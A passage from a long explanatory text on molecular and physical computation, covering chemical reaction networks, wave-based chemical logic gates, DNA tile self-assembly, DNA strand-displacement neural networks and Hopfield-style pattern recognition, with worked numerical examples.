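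*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) has since reduced the model to a single ball, proving that one ball bouncing between fixed walls on a flat table can imitate any Turing machine. Earlier constructions needed many balls, a third dimension or moving walls. In this one, the ball's position represents the entire tape, curved walls move the machine along it, and rippled walls read and write. Therefore, no general method can decide whether a given path will ever repeat itself. But the walls need infinitely many ripples, and the tape is stored in the exact value of the ball's position. Akhlaghpour considers this kind of memory impossible to build.

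### Reacting chemicals

Theorists describe a mixture of chemicals as a chemical reaction network, a list of reactions with the starting concentrations as input and later concentrations as output. A simple example has a single reaction, X₁ + X₂ → Y, in which one unit of X₁ combines with one unit of X₂ to make one unit of Y. The reaction stops when either X₁ or X₂ runs out, so the final amount of Y is the smaller of the two starting amounts. If each input is either 0 or 1 unit, the reaction makes Y only when both are 1, so it acts as an AND gate.

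The maximum takes four reactions, which Chen, Doty and colleagues (2021), in *Rate-Independent Computation in Continuous Chemical Reaction Networks*, use as their introductory example. Starting with 3 units of X₁ and 5 of X₂, the amounts change as follows:

| Reaction | Units of reaction | Y | Z₁ | Z₂ | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ → Z₁ + Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ → Z₂ + Y | 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
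| Z₁ + Z₂ → K | 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Y + K → nothing | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first two reactions make the sum, the third makes the minimum, and the fourth subtracts the minimum from the sum, leaving the maximum. ("Nothing" means waste that doesn't react further.) With inputs of 0 or 1, the maximum is OR. If the last reaction is changed so that each K removes two units of Y, the result is the difference between the inputs, here 2, which is XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1.

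All four reactions actually run at once, but this doesn't affect the answer, because any K that forms early simply removes some Y early. The result depends only on how many units of each substance go into and come out of each reaction, and temperature does not change these whole numbers. Chen and colleagues proved that networks that must be right at any reaction speed can compute exactly the continuous functions made of straight pieces with rational coefficients, if the difference between two concentrations represents each value. These functions include minimum and maximum but not the product of two inputs. They also exclude a sharp threshold, because its output jumps. The networks can therefore do AND, OR and XOR even though they cannot reproduce an ideal threshold unit. With a fixed supply of extra substances at the start, they compute the same functions as networks of ReLU units, a common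 kind of artificial neuron whose output stays at 0 until its weighted sum is positive and then rises in proportion.

When these networks are chained, a signal needed in two places must first be split by a reaction such as X → A + B, because X₁ + X₂ → Y uses up its inputs. In the maximum network, Y rises to as much as 8 before falling to 5, so a later reaction that consumes Y might take the surplus before K removes it. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by representing the output as the difference between two substances, Y⁺ and Y⁻. The network makes 3 units of Y⁻ instead of destroying 3 units of Y⁺, and later reactions can safely use both. The networks still don't restore weakened signals. The minimum and maximum always equal one of the inputs, so a 1 that has faded to 0.8 may stay at 0.8 through any number of gates.

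Reaction networks can also be Turing-complete if the number of molecules serves as memory. In the standard proof, reactions simulate a register machine, which has a few counters and a list of instructions. Each instruction either adds 1 to a counter or subtracts 1 from it, jumping to a different instruction if the counter is already at zero. Register machines can compute everything that Turing machines can. *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks* (2018), a tutorial, shows how to translate the instructions into reactions. One molecule, Q, represents the current instruction, and the number of C molecules is the value of a counter. The reaction Q → C + Q′ adds 1 and moves to instruction Q′, Q + C → Q′ subtracts 1, and Q → Q″ is the jump for a counter at zero.

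This last reaction can wrongly happen while C molecules are present, because a reaction can require that a molecule be there but not that it be absent. Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues (2008), in *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks*, therefore accepted a small chance of error. In the tutorial's version of their method, the jump can happen only after a timer molecule has passed through several steps, while molecules of another kind, D, keep pushing it back. During this delay, Q will very probably meet a C if there is one. Every subtraction adds another D, so the delay grows and the chance of error shrinks. If the chance of error stayed at 1 per cent for each step of the computation, an error would be almost certain over a long run, but if it shrinks fast enough, the total chance can stay below 1 per cent even over an endless run.

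The proof assumes that there is exactly one instruction molecule and that it is never lost. Chen and colleagues consider algorithms that depend on a single molecule infeasible at present, because any one molecule may be damaged. Molecules can also pack only so tightly, so the container must grow along with the counters. Soloveichik and colleagues say that building such a system "would be difficult".

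Computing with molecule counts is much more limited if no error is allowed. Cummings, Doty and Soloveichik explain in *Probability 1 computation with chemical reaction networks* that a network that must settle on an answer that can no longer change is limited to "semilinear" questions. These are built from comparisons and remainder tests, such as whether there are more X than Y or whether the number of X is a multiple of 3.

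Other universality results use concentrations instead of counts. According to *Graphical Conditions for Rate Independence in Chemical Reaction Networks* (2020), a finite set of substances can compute any computable function of real numbers. This requires exact rate laws and concentrations of unlimited precision. *Rate-independent continuous inhibitory chemical reaction networks are Turing-universal* (2024) removes the dependence on rates by adding inhibition, where the presence of one substance blocks a reaction. Inhibition provides the missing test for absence, but only if the block is perfect and the substance can run out completely. All these proofs apply to idealised chemistry. Chen and colleagues note that designed DNA strands can in principle carry out any reaction network, and chemists have used this approach to implement some of the theory in the laboratory.

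### Colliding waves

Experimenters have built logic gates in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, in which a chemical mixture swings back and forth between two states instead of settling into one. In a thin layer, the change can travel as a wave, as each patch sets off the next. A patch that has just reacted needs time to recover, so two waves that meet head-on both vanish. Kenneth Showalter's laboratory produced the first working gates of this kind in 1994, according to *Towards constructing one-bit binary adder in excitable chemical medium* (2010). The waves ran along channels whose shape determined the logic.

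Stevens, Adamatzky and colleagues (2012), in *Time-dependent wave selection for information processing in excitable media*, used a light-sensitive excitable medium and drew channels on it with a digital projector. A wave stands for 1 and no wave for 0. Joining two channels gives OR, because a wave from either gets through. Where the paths of waves A and B meet, A reaches the exit only if there is no B to cancel it, which gives A AND NOT B. With a wave that always arrives, these two gates can also make NOT and AND. The constant wave AND NOT B is NOT B, and A AND NOT (A AND NOT B) is A AND B. Stevens and colleagues also projected valves at the junctions that opened and closed at regular intervals and let waves through according to their travel times. Their circuit was the most complex anyone had built in this medium at the time.

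Of the four systems described here, this one restores its signals most naturally. The medium supplies each wave with chemical energy, so a wave does not fade as it travels, and a forked channel can carry a full wave down each branch. But like a stretch of axon, a patch of the medium reacts only to a large enough disturbance and then needs time to recover. The gates are therefore a less clear-cut example of logic without neuron-like parts than the billiard balls, even though they contain no cells.

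In a less excitable mixture, a wave travels as a small fragment that keeps its shape for a while, instead of spreading in all directions. These fragments behave rather like billiard balls. *On computing in fine-grained compartmentalised Belousov-Zhabotinsky medium* (2010) treats a new fragment formed by a collision as the result of AND, and a fragment that continues undisturbed as the result of AND NOT. Adamatzky, De Lacy Costello and Bull (2010), in *On polymorphic logical gates in sub-excitable chemical medium*, simulated a gate that computes NOR under bright light and XNOR under dim light. No single threshold unit can compute XNOR or XOR.

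Most of the more ambitious results come from simulations. Adamatzky (2015), in *Binary full adder, made of fusion gates, in sub-excitable Belousov-Zhabotinsky system*, simulated a one-bit adder made of two connected gates and noted that there had been little work on joining such gates into arithmetic circuits. *Computational Modalities of Belousov-Zhabotinsky Encapsulated Vesicles* (2010) shows, as work in progress, a laboratory AND gate with both inputs on, which confirms one of the four rows of its truth table. Waves start from silver particles on a gel, meet in a central disc and spread into the output disc.

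### DNA tiles

DNA tiles can perform another kind of logic, in which each row of a truth table is a separate type of molecule. Rothemund, Papadakis and Winfree (2004) built such tiles for XOR in *Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles*. Each tile has four sticky ends, short single strands that bind only to matching ones. The two lower ends represent the inputs, and both upper ends carry the output, so two tiles in the next layer can use each result. For example, the tile for inputs 0 and 1 has a 0 end and a 1 end below, and two 1 ends above.

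Computation begins from a long DNA strand that holds a row of input tiles. Each pair of neighbouring tiles presents two ends, and only one type of tile matches both. By attaching there, that tile computes the XOR of the pair. A bottom row with a single 1 among 0s gives 1 1 in the next layer, followed by 1 0 1, 1 1 1 1 and 1 0 0 0 1, with 0s on either side. As more rows are added, they form a Sierpinski triangle, a pattern of triangles within triangles.

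The logic depends on the same rule as in the image-sorting tiles: two bonds hold a tile in place and one does not. In Rothemund and colleagues' model, any tile, right or wrong, arrives at a free site at a rate proportional to e^(−G), where G is larger when tiles are scarcer. A tile with b matching ends falls off at a rate proportional to e^(−bE), where E is the strength of one bond. One of their simulations used G = 17 and E = 8.8. A tile held by one bond then leaves about 3,600 times as fast as new tiles arrive, while a tile held by two leaves only about half as fast as they arrive. Since bonds weaken with heat, experimenters can reach this regime by choosing the temperature. (Whether a tile that needs two bonds is itself a threshold unit is a separate question. The site as a whole, which computes XOR, is not one.)

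Two tile designs worked. Under an atomic force microscope, which traces a surface with a fine tip, the crystals showed recognisable triangles of 100 to 200 correct tiles. Between 1 and 10 per cent of tiles were wrong, compared with the 0.1 to 1 per cent that the model predicted. Such errors matter because later layers copy them. At a 2 per cent error rate, a patch of 100 tiles has about a 13 per cent chance of having no errors.

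In 2019, Woods, Doty and colleagues reported far more reliable tiles in *Diverse and robust molecular algorithms using reprogrammable DNA self-assembly*. Their tiles are single strands that grow into a tube from a folded DNA seed, which carries six input bits. Each layer of the tube applies seven gates to the layer before it. To reduce errors, they replaced every tile with a block of four. Growth can then usually continue past a wrong tile only after a second mistake, and the wrong tile tends to fall off before that happens. The full set has 355 kinds of tile. An experimenter programs a circuit by picking about 100 of them, mixing them with seeds, and keeping the mixture at about 51 °C for a day or more.

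With this set they ran 21 circuits, all of which worked at the first attempt. Some sorted bits, recognised palindromes or tested whether a number was a multiple of 3. The team designed or discovered 18 of the 21 circuits after ordering the DNA, so the tiles were not tailored to those results. One circuit used XOR gates to determine whether the number of 1s in the input was odd. It moves the 1s towards the centre of the tube, where they cancel in pairs, and a leftover 1 continues as a visible stripe. The team tried all 64 possible inputs and got the right answer for each. The experiment meets the tests for a claimed computation about as well as any non-electronic system has, because the team fixed the sequences for 0 and 1 beforehand and the seed held only the input.

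Across all 21 circuits, Woods and colleagues counted 1,419 errors in an estimated 4,600,351 attachments, or 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a patch of 100 tiles has a 97 per cent chance of having no errors. Only 61.1 per cent of the seeds grew tubes, but a seed that fails to grow produces no output rather than a wrong one.

Tile crystals also have memory that fixed networks lack, because each new layer stores the next state in added material. Rothemund and colleagues argue that the same scheme, with one tile for every pair of inputs, could run any one-dimensional cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same local rule. Some of these automata are Turing-complete. With their tile design, sticky ends can be distinct enough for about 20 symbols, enough for several known universal machines. Nobody had run one at useful length. Woods and colleagues ran Rule 110, a universal automaton,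 but with only three cells, and a universal computation would need a row that can grow as wide as the problem requires.

People designed all of these tiles. Woods and colleagues suggest that evolution could adjust how proteins assemble in a similar way, by changing how much of each protein a cell makes, but they offer this as an analogy and did not test it in an organism.

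## Neural networks built from DNA and other molecules

Tile crystals compute without any part that adds up its inputs. Other researchers have instead copied the neuron one operation at a time, first on paper and later in test tubes. Their systems contain no nerve cells, but by design they contain many neuron-like units.

### The chemical neuron

Research on how biochemical reactions might process information goes back at least to the 1960s, according to *On reaction network implementations of neural networks*. In 1991, Allen Hjelmfelt, Edward Weinberger and John Ross published a complete design for a chemical neuron in *Chemical implementation of neural networks and Turing machines*. Their neuron is a set of reactions that convert a substance B into a substance A and back, while the total amount of the two stays constant. The neuron is firing when most of the material is A and silent when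 most of it is B. A catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up, drives the change from B to A. Below a critical concentration of catalyst, nearly all the material is B, and just above it, nearly all is A.

The neurons influence one another through this catalyst. When neuron 1 fires, its A binds to an enzyme that serves only the connection from neuron 1 to neuron 3, and the enzyme becomes an active catalyst for neuron 3. Neuron 2 does the same with its own enzyme. In terms of a threshold unit, the weight of a connection is the amount of its enzyme, the weighted sum is the total amount of active catalyst, and the threshold is the critical concentration. In an inhibitory connection, a firing neighbour lowers the amount of active catalyst. If the critical concentration is 1 unit, neuron 3 computes AND when each firing neighbour activates 0.6 units of catalyst, and OR when each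 activates 1.2.

This was a mathematical model. Building a large network from it would require a different set of substances for every neuron, and each set would have to react in the same way as the others but never with them. Ordinary chemistry offers few such sets, but DNA offers a great many, because strands with unrelated sequences largely do not interact even though they follow the same rules.

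### Strand displacement

Most DNA neural networks run on a single kind of reaction, strand displacement, in which one strand pushes another off a shared partner:

1. An output strand lies paired with a longer gate strand. A short stretch of the gate strand, the toehold, sticks out unpaired.
2. An input strand that matches the toehold and the stretch next to it binds to the toehold.
3. The input strand competes with the output strand for the rest of the gate, one unit at a time. The boundary between the two moves back and forth at random.
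4. When the boundary reaches the far end, the output strand falls off. It can now act as the input to another gate.

Many gates share the same toehold, so a strand with the wrong sequence may bind to one, but it can't push its way along the rest of the gate and soon drops off. *Scaling up molecular pattern recognition with DNA-based winner-take-all neural networks* (Cherry and Qian, 2018) uses toeholds 5 or 7 units long, followed by stretches of 15 or 20. A reaction's speed rises exponentially with toehold length, so giving one reaction a slightly longer toehold can make it finish before another has properly started.

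Lulu Qian and Erik Winfree's version of the gate, the seesaw gate, has a toehold on each side, so the output strand can also come back and push the input off. If the tube holds plenty of a third strand, called the fuel, that strand pushes the input off and takes its place. The input is then free to release an output strand from another gate. It acts as a catalyst, so a small amount of input can eventually release the output from every gate of that kind.

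### A two-input unit in a tube

A threshold unit made this way needs four kinds of reaction. Concentrations are in nanomolar (nM); 1 nM is about 600 billion molecules per millilitre.

Each input strand has its own weight molecules, which are gates already loaded with an output strand. If the input is present, it releases the output strands from all of them, so the amount released depends on how many weight molecules the experimenter added and hardly at all on the amount of input. Further gates sum the inputs by exchanging the released strands for one common strand, S. Another double strand, with a longer toehold, sets the threshold by binding S irreversibly, so S builds up only after these double strands are used up. The leftover S then restores the signal by acting as a catalyst that releases the strands from a fixed stock of output gates.

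Let both weights be 100 nM and the stock of output gates also 100 nM:

| Inputs present | S released | Left with 120 nM of traps | Output | Left with 60 nM of traps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| X₂ only | 100 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| both | 200 | 80 | 100 | 140 | 100 |

The unit computes AND with 120 nM of traps and OR with 60 nM. Cutting the weight of X₂ to 40 nM would make the OR unit's output independent of X₂, because the traps would capture all 40 nM of S.

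The output is 100 nM whether 40 or 140 nM of S is left over. The unit therefore restores a weak 1 to full strength, which the minimum and maximum reactions could not do. One input strand can also serve several units, because it is not used up in the reactions. Amplification is also the main weakness of these circuits. Gates occasionally release a strand that no input has displaced, and a small leak that gets past the traps is amplified into a full-strength wrong answer.

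### Four neurons and four scientists

Qian, Winfree and Jehoshua Bruck joined four such units into a network in 2011, in *Neural network computation with DNA strand displacement cascades*. It contained 112 DNA strands, as Foresight Institute's *A four-artificial-neuron network from 112 DNA strands* reports, and it stored four patterns of four bits, each describing a scientist. A player thought of one of the scientists and added strands that stood for clues. The network then supplied the remaining answers by recalling a stored pattern, as in Hopfield's model of memory, and could do so even when the clues were incomplete or partly wrong.

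Such a network needs negative weights, but a concentration can't fall below zero, a limit that *Pattern recognition in living cells through the lens of machine learning* points out for DNA classifiers in general. The solution is to represent each bit with two strands, one for 1 and one for 0. A positive weight on the "x is 0" strand can then replace a negative weight on the "x is 1" strand, because subtracting 1 when x is on has the same effect as adding 1 when x is off and raising the threshold by 1.

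This doubles the number of signals, and every neuron in a Hopfield network connects to every other. Cherry (2024), in *Molecular Pattern Recognition and Supervised Learning in DNA-based Neural Networks*, judged that a tube version with more than four bits would be very hard to build, partly because the network must update its units many times before it settles.

### The winner-take-all network

Cherry and Qian avoided these problems in 2018 by changing the threshold. Each stored pattern, or memory, has its own weighted sum, and the network selects the memory with the largest sum. They replaced the traps with annihilators, double strands with a toehold at each end, one for sum strand S₁ and one for S₂. If S₁ binds alone, it peels the annihilator open as far as the middle and then falls off. If S₁ and S₂ bind together, they meet in the middle and split the annihilator into two waste pieces,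 using up one strand of each kind. This continues until only the more abundant kind remains, and the remaining strands empty the output gates. Annihilation has to happen before restoration, so it must be much faster. The annihilators' toeholds are two units longer, which makes annihilation about 100 times faster.

In one of Cherry and Qian's smaller tests, the stored patterns are the letters L and T on a three-by-three pixel grid. Each letter has five dark pixels, and each dark pixel in a memory has 10 nM of weight molecule. The input is an L with its last pixel missing. It shares four pixels with the stored L and two with the stored T, so the tube makes 40 nM of S₁ and 20 nM of S₂. Annihilation leaves 20 nM of S₁, which releases the full 50 nM of output for L. They tried 28 damaged letters with one to five wrong pixels, and the tube classified all of them correctly.

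Competition between two memories acts as a single threshold unit. L wins if its sum minus T's sum is positive, and that difference is itself a weighted sum in which each pixel's weight is its L weight minus its T weight. Pixels that belong only to T in effect have negative weights, although no concentration is below zero. A two-memory network therefore has the same limits as a single threshold unit and could not compute XOR from two input strands.

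For the handwritten 6s and 7s, an electronic computer first reduced each image to its 20 strongest pixels and centred it. It then averaged 100 examples of each digit, kept the 20 most common pixels and converted their averages into concentrations of weight molecules, such as 3.6 nM for one pixel of the 6 and 6.2 nM for one pixel of the 7. Every input strand present had a concentration of 5 nM. Testing one image took 104 kinds of molecule, out of the 184 needed for all possible images.

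The perfect score on 36 test images shows that the molecules compare two sums correctly when the sums are clearly different, but it isn't an estimate of accuracy on handwriting in general. Cherry and Qian first calculated both sums for more than 14,000 examples in a standard database. About 2 per cent of the images would be matched to the wrong memory even if the chemistry were perfect, and for another 8 per cent the sums were too close to compare reliably. They took the 36 from the remaining 90 per cent and spread them across the range. Within that limit, the tube recognised images that were very different from the memory. Some differed from it in 30 pixels and shared only 5 of their 20 dark pixels with it.

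Adding memories is harder because each pair of sums needs its own annihilator, so nine digits would take 36. Cherry and Qian needed only six because they sorted the digits into three groups in two different ways, like the rows and columns of a three-by-three table. For a 4, for example, the outputs for the first row and the first column both light up. The network gave the right pair for all 99 images they tried, 11 for each digit from 1 to 9. However, the correct group would have the largest sum in both sortings for only 47 per cent of the images in the database, and by a comfortable margin for about half of those. The 99 test images came from that half, which is less than a quarter of the database.

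As Cherry explains, the mixture does not record which pixels are neighbours, so the image could equally well be a single line of 100 pixels. Scrambling the pixels of the memories and the inputs in the same way would not change the answers, but moving a digit sideways can ruin the result. In 2022 Xiewei Xiong and colleagues partly supplied this spatial structure with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights to different patches of the image. *Lipid vesicle-based molecular robots* reports that it could sort 144-bit patterns into 32 categories, though Cherry says it needed several separate steps.

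### Learning in the tube

In all these networks, a computer or a person chose the weights. In Cherry and Qian's *Supervised learning in DNA neural networks* (2025), chemical reactions in the test tube set them instead. Supervised learning means learning from examples that come with the right answer. Here, each training example consists of the strands for an image and a label, which is another molecular signal that represents the digit.

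The weight molecules are all present at the start, but blocked. There is one kind for each combination of pixel and digit, or 200 for 100 pixels and two digits. When an image strand and a label arrive together, strand displacement releases an activator, a strand specific to that pixel and digit. Huang and Noh (2025), in *DNA Circuits That Learn*, describe how these activators accumulate over the training examples and then turn into working weights. Caltech calls the weights molecular wires that training switches on. Each activator unblocks only an equal amount of weight, so its concentration sets the strength of the wire.

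Suppose that each example adds 2 nM of activator for every dark pixel. After three examples of a 0, a pixel that was dark in all three has a weight of 6 nM in the memory for 0, while a pixel that was dark only once has a weight of 2 nM. The memory is a running total of the examples, much like the averages the computer supplied in 2018. The order of the examples shouldn't affect the total, and Cherry's thesis includes tests of training in different orders. After training, the experimenter adds an unlabeled image and the sums compete as before, with red light indicating a 0 and blue light a 1.

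Cherry trained networks on three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 3 and 4, and 6 and 7. The same set of molecules can learn different patterns, so its task depends on its training examples as well as on the sequences the designers ordered. The test images were not used in training, and a claimed computation should have to pass this kind of test.

According to *A profile in courage*, an essay by a reader of the paper, the system uses about 1,200 different strands and is 53 to 81 per cent accurate, depending on the digit. With two digits to choose from, guessing would be right half the time, so the lowest accuracy is barely better than chance unless the figure counts undecided outputs as errors. More strands also create more opportunities for unintended interactions. Cherry and Qian abandoned their first design after three years because each repair caused a new fault.

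A trained memory lasts for at least days, and for months if the DNA is frozen, but it works only once. When the network multiplies an input by a weight, the input strand empties the weight molecules, and nothing reloads them. The process also turns the fuel into waste. The molecules end up in a more stable arrangement than the one they started in, and they stay there.

Using up the memory also limits how the network can learn. Most artificial networks learn by repeatedly producing an output, measuring its error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. In this network, producing a single output would destroy the weights that needed adjusting. Cherry and Qian's rule instead adds every example to the total, whether or not the network would have classified it correctly.

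### Recharging with heat

Tianqi Song and Qian found a way to reset DNA circuits with heat, also in 2025. When a hot solution cools, a strand with the right sequence folds up on itself before it finds its best partner. This leaves it stuck in a state with more energy than its final one. An input strand releases it, and the circuit computes as it moves towards equilibrium. Heating the tube again pulls the strands apart, and cooling returns them to the high-energy state. The same heat can thus power any circuit built on this principle, whereas ordinary strand displacement needs a specific fuel strand for each reaction.

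Song and Qian built both logic circuits and neural networks this way. The largest involved more than 200 different molecules, and the system completed at least 16 rounds of computation, according to Lara Translate's *DNA circuits store data*. Learning from mistakes requires repeated rounds, and Song and Qian suggest their method could make iterative learning possible, but don't claim to have achieved it. Heat can also reset DNA computers that don't imitate neurons. In September 2026, Zhang Jiaxin's *最复杂、速度最快的分子计算机诞生* reported that a machine from Maynooth University in Ireland had added numbers and run up to 25 computations in a row by heating and cooling strands on a long DNA scaffold.

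### Networks that run on enzymes

Another way to keep a circuit working is to supply enzymes that continually make and destroy strands. Shu Okumura and colleagues did this with three enzymes in *Nonlinear decision-making with enzymatic neural networks* (2022). A polymerase copies a short DNA template, a nickase cuts the copy so that it can come off, and an exonuclease destroys loose strands. The templates set the weights and the biases, which shift the threshold up or down. Because strands constantly disappear, a signal can fall as well as rise, and a unit switches sharply when production overtakes destruction.

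Okumura and colleagues built neurons that could take a majority vote among ten inputs. They then put neurons in two layers, so that the output came on only when the concentration of a microRNA, a kind of short RNA that cells make, lay between a lower and an upper limit. A single threshold unit with one input can't do that, because it stays on at every concentration above its threshold if its weight is positive, and at every concentration below it if its weight is negative. Cherry and Qian had proposed networks of several layers as future work in 2018.

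*Harnessing DNA computing and nanopore decoding for practical applications* describes their most elaborate circuit, which sorts pairs of concentrations. Each pair can be plotted as a point on a plane. Two neurons each divide the plane with a straight line and light up for points on one side of it. A NOR gate lights up for points where neither neuron does. Four templates connect the two inputs to the neurons, three with positive weights and one with a negative weight. The circuit ran in droplets about the size of a cell.

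The enzymes also consume fuel when the inputs are not changing. Song and Qian, in a passage reprinted in Briefly's *Heat-rechargeable computation in DNA logic circuits and neural networks*, argue against using enzymes partly because this wastes energy and limits how long a circuit can run. They also argue that circuits without enzymes cope better with changes in temperature and salt. Okumura and colleagues argue that networks without enzymes leak and respond too gradually to be stacked easily in layers.

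### Wires that respond to acid

Xiong, Xu and colleagues built DNA neural networks whose connections change with acidity, described in *Environment-adaptive molecular neural networks enabled by heterogeneous threshold DNA neuron*, published on 18 November 2026. They attached an acid-sensitive switch to each weight. In acid, part of the switch folds into a triple helix and brings the toehold next to the stretch that the input strand must match. Otherwise the two stay apart and the weight has no effect. By changing the switch's sequence, they made versions that work up to pH 6, 7 or 8 (a lower pH is more acidic). Adding acid turned a neuron on, and adding alkali turned it off again in the same tube.

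They used these switches in a network with 64-bit inputs. Under less acidic conditions only some of the connections work, and the network sorts patterns into two broad classes. More acid brings in the rest, and the same molecules then tell four patterns apart. The acid doesn't teach the network anything, because the experimenters fixed all the weights beforehand and the acidity only selects which of them count. (The thresholds in the paper's title are levels of acidity. A neuron still needs an ordinary threshold for its weighted sum.)

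Other groups have worked on building larger networks. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes a system that keeps parts of the network on separate magnetic beads to prevent unwanted reactions. It also describes a DNA Hopfield network that solves Sudoku puzzles by settling into a stable state. Researchers have also written a learning rule into the genes of living bacteria (*A genetically encoded local learning rule enables physical learning in engineered bacteria*).

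### What copying a neuron can show

These experiments show that classifying patterns does not require nerve cells. The tubes contain none, and they classify patterns under a decoding map that the designers fixed in advance. When the learning also happens in the tube, critics can no longer object that an electronic computer did the interesting part, although a computer still prepared the images.

These networks can't show whether computation requires neuron-like units, because all of them were designed with such units. Even the DNA circuits that researchers describe as ordinary logic are little help. Qian and Winfree's 2011 logic circuit, which computed square roots, built its AND and OR gates from sums and traps in the same proportions as the table above. The threshold was 1.2 times one input for AND and 0.6 times for OR, so each gate was a threshold unit.

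Cherry and Qian used a computer to compare their network with circuits of logic gates. Eight gates were enough to match it on all the Ls and Ts they had tested in the tube, but 21 were needed to match it on every input it can classify. For the handwritten digits, circuits of up to 23 gates handled the tested images but did badly on the rest of the database. This comparison puts the logic circuits at a slight disadvantage, because the software could use only the 16 most important pixels. NAND gates can carry out any truth table, including the network's, so the neuron-like design saves parts here but is not indispensable. It is also easier to reprogram, because an experimenter can make it sort different patterns by changing the concentrations of the weight molecules, whereas a fixed logic circuit would need a new set of molecules.

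## Pattern recognition in self-assembly and chemical mixtures

Qian, Cherry and others designed their DNA networks to compute weighted sums. Some other mixtures sort patterns even though nobody designed any molecule in them to act as a neuron. They resemble a neural network only in how the whole mixture behaves, and researchers usually compare them with John Hopfield's 1982 neural network model of memory.

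### The Hopfield network

Each unit in a Hopfield network is either on (+1) or off (−1), and every pair of units i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ that works equally in both directions. The units update one at a time. Each one adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the weights, and takes the sign of the result:

xᵢ ← sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ)

If the sum is exactly 0, the unit keeps its state. Each unit is therefore a threshold unit with a threshold of 0, except that "off" counts as −1.

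The weights follow a rule based on the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that neurons strengthen their connection when they are active together. Storing a pattern adds 1 to the weight between each pair of units that have the same state in it, and subtracts 1 if their states differ. Several patterns can share one set of weights because their contributions add up.

For example, six units can store pattern A, + + + − − −, and pattern B, + + − + − +. Units 1 and 2 match in both patterns, so the weight between them is 2. Units 1 and 3 match in A but differ in B, so their weight is 0. Six of the fifteen pairs have nonzero weights. Pairs 1–2 and 4–6 have a weight of 2, and pairs 1–5, 2–5, 3–4 and 3–6 have a weight of −2.

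Suppose the network starts from a damaged copy of A in which unit 3 is off:

| Unit | Pattern A | Pattern B | Damaged copy | Weighted sum | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | 4 | + |
| 2 | + | + | + | 4 | + |
| 3 | + | − | − | 4 | + |
| 4 | − | + | − | 0 | − |
| 5 | − | − | − | −4 | − |
| 6 | − | + | − | 0 | − |

Unit 3 switches on because units 4 and 6 are off and both have negative weights to it. The sums for units 4 and 6 then become −4, and nothing changes after that. The network has recovered A, which differed from the copy in one unit, rather than B, which differed in two.

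Hopfield showed that such a network always comes to rest, because its updates never raise a quantity that he called the energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over all pairs of units

A pair lowers the energy if its units agree and their weight is positive, or if they disagree and the weight is negative. In pattern A all six weighted pairs lower the energy, so the total is −12. In the damaged copy pairs 3–4 and 3–6 raise it instead, so the total is −4. Each time a unit changes state, the energy falls by twice the size of that unit's weighted sum, here a drop of 8. Because the energy falls with every change and there are only 64 possible states, the network must soon reach a state where no single change can lower its energy. The stored patterns lie at the bottom of valleys in this energy landscape, which makes them attractors.

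Flipping every unit in a stored pattern also gives the bottom of a valley, and other false valleys appear as the network stores more patterns. A large network can store about 13.8 random patterns per 100 units if a few wrong units in each recalled pattern are acceptable.

The units in this network are neuron-like, but the landscape doesn't have to come from neuron-like units. Molecules also tend to move towards lower-energy states, so a mixture with the right valleys might recall patterns without any part dedicated to adding up inputs.

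### How a seed forms

Nucleation is the slow first step of assembly, in which a small seed forms that can then grow quickly. It is slow because a small cluster of tiles is usually unstable. When a tile joins a cluster, it can no longer move freely through the solution, which raises the free energy, while each bond it makes lowers the free energy. Tiles in a small cluster have few neighbours, so they make too few bonds to offset the increase.

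Suppose each tile costs 10 units of free energy and each bond returns 6. A square cluster with k tiles on each side has k² tiles and 2k(k−1) bonds:

| Square | Tiles | Bonds | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 40 | 10 |
| 6 × 6 | 36 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 84 | −14 |

A cluster of fewer than nine tiles tends to fall apart, and one of more than nine tends to grow. The free energy peaks at the critical seed, a 3 × 3 square, and seeds form at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−G), where G is the free energy at this peak.

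Tripling a tile's concentration lowers the free energy needed to add it to a seed by ln 3, or about 1.1 kT, so any seed that contains the tile forms three times as often. If all nine tiles in a seed are three times as common, the seed forms 3⁹, or about 19,700, times as often. But if those nine tiles are scattered so that no seed contains more than one of them, no seed forms more than three times as often. Raising the concentrations of a set of tiles therefore speeds up a shape's formation far more if those tiles sit next to one another in the shape.

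### From flags to photographs

Evans and colleagues used this effect in the mixture that sorted photographs. Its 917 tiles can build three shapes that look roughly like the letters H, A and M, each made of 480 or 496 tiles. Every tile is a strand of 42 DNA units with four binding sites. Of the 917 tiles, 168 appear in all three shapes, 203 in two and 546 in only one. A tile that two shapes share has different neighbours in each.

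The design partly resembles Hebbian learning. In the first version, the shared tiles could not bind to one another, and each shape had its own extra tiles that held the shared ones together in a particular arrangement. Adding a shape meant adding a set of these connecting tiles, much as storing a pattern adds to the weights of a Hopfield network. For the final version, a program started from 1,456 different tiles and merged pairs across shapes. It allowed a merger only if wrong tiles would still attach by only a single bond, which is too weak to hold them.

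When all the tiles were equally common, similar amounts of H, A and M formed. This suggests that the speed of nucleation determines which shape appears. If the mixture had settled into its most stable state, one shape would have dominated because of small differences in size.

Evans and colleagues then tested the effect of neighbouring tiles with 37 patterns called flags. Each flag raised the concentration of the shared tiles in a 5 × 5 area of one shape, where they form a chequerboard, from 50 to 880 nM. The team cooled the tubes from 48 to 46 °C over 100 hours. Dyes that dim when a particular part of a shape assembles showed which shape was growing and where it had started. About half of the flags reliably produced the intended shape. The others either produced a mixture or grew poorly, and the team could not find out why.

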